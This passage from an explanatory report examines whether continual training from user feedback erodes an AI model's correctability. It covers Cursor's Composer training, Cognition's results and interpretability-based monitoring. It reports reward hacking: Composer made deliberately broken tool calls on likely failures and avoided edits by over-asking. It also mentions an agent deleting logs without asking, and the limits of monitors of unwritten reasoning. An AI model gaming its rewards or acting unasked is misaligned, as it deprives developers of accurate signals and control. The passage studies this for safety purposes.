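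Other developers could adopt the same approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* provides an open-source recipe in which the editor reports a suggestion as rejected if the user does not accept it within 10 seconds. GitHub, by contrast, improves the next-edit model in its Copilot assistant through periodic releases. There is little evidence on larger general-purpose models. The outlet Aigazine reported in February 2026 that Grok 4.20 went through a weekly cycle of deployment, feedback, learning and validation, but did not make clear whether each cycle changed the weights.

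### What developers report

Neither of Cursor's accounts reports a measure of plasticity or correctability. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures show that the training improved performance, but they don't measure how easily the model would accept a correction. To detect a slow decline in correctability, developers would need to compare each checkpoint with a fixed baseline, not just with the previous checkpoint. If every update reduced correctability by 0.5%, no single step would stand out, but after 200 updates only 37% of the original would remain.

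Cursor did correct Composer during this training, however. Composer had learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training program discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Cursor began counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Its editing rate fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

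In the second case, Composer asked too often, whereas the log-file agent asked too rarely. Jackson and colleagues say that the new reward stabilised Composer's behaviour, so it was still correctable in at least this respect. They do not say how many updates the correction took. If developers recorded that number each time they fixed a reward, they could see, without a separate drill, whether comparable corrections needed more updates over time.

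Cognition, another company that trains coding agents, has published some evidence that heavily trained models can keep learning. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) started from Kimi K2.7, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and raised its score on a coding benchmark from 30.1% to 42.3%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a rise from 44.2% to 50.0% on the same benchmark for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. These scores do not show whether the earlier training had made the models harder to change, because they include no comparison with a less heavily trained checkpoint. Also, neither model had to unlearn a fault.

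Pan and colleagues name one problem related to plasticity, entropy collapse, in which a model's choices become so predictable that reinforcement learning has few alternatives to learn from. For example, an agent that almost never asks before deleting would rarely give its developers a chance to reward asking. Developers could instead train it directly on examples of asking.

Some developers already monitor their models' internal activity, though to detect misbehaviour rather than to measure plasticity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten thinking than earlier Claude models. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate internal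 activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Even a reliable monitor of this kind might reveal that an agent was about to delete a log file without asking, but not how much training it would take to correct that behaviour.
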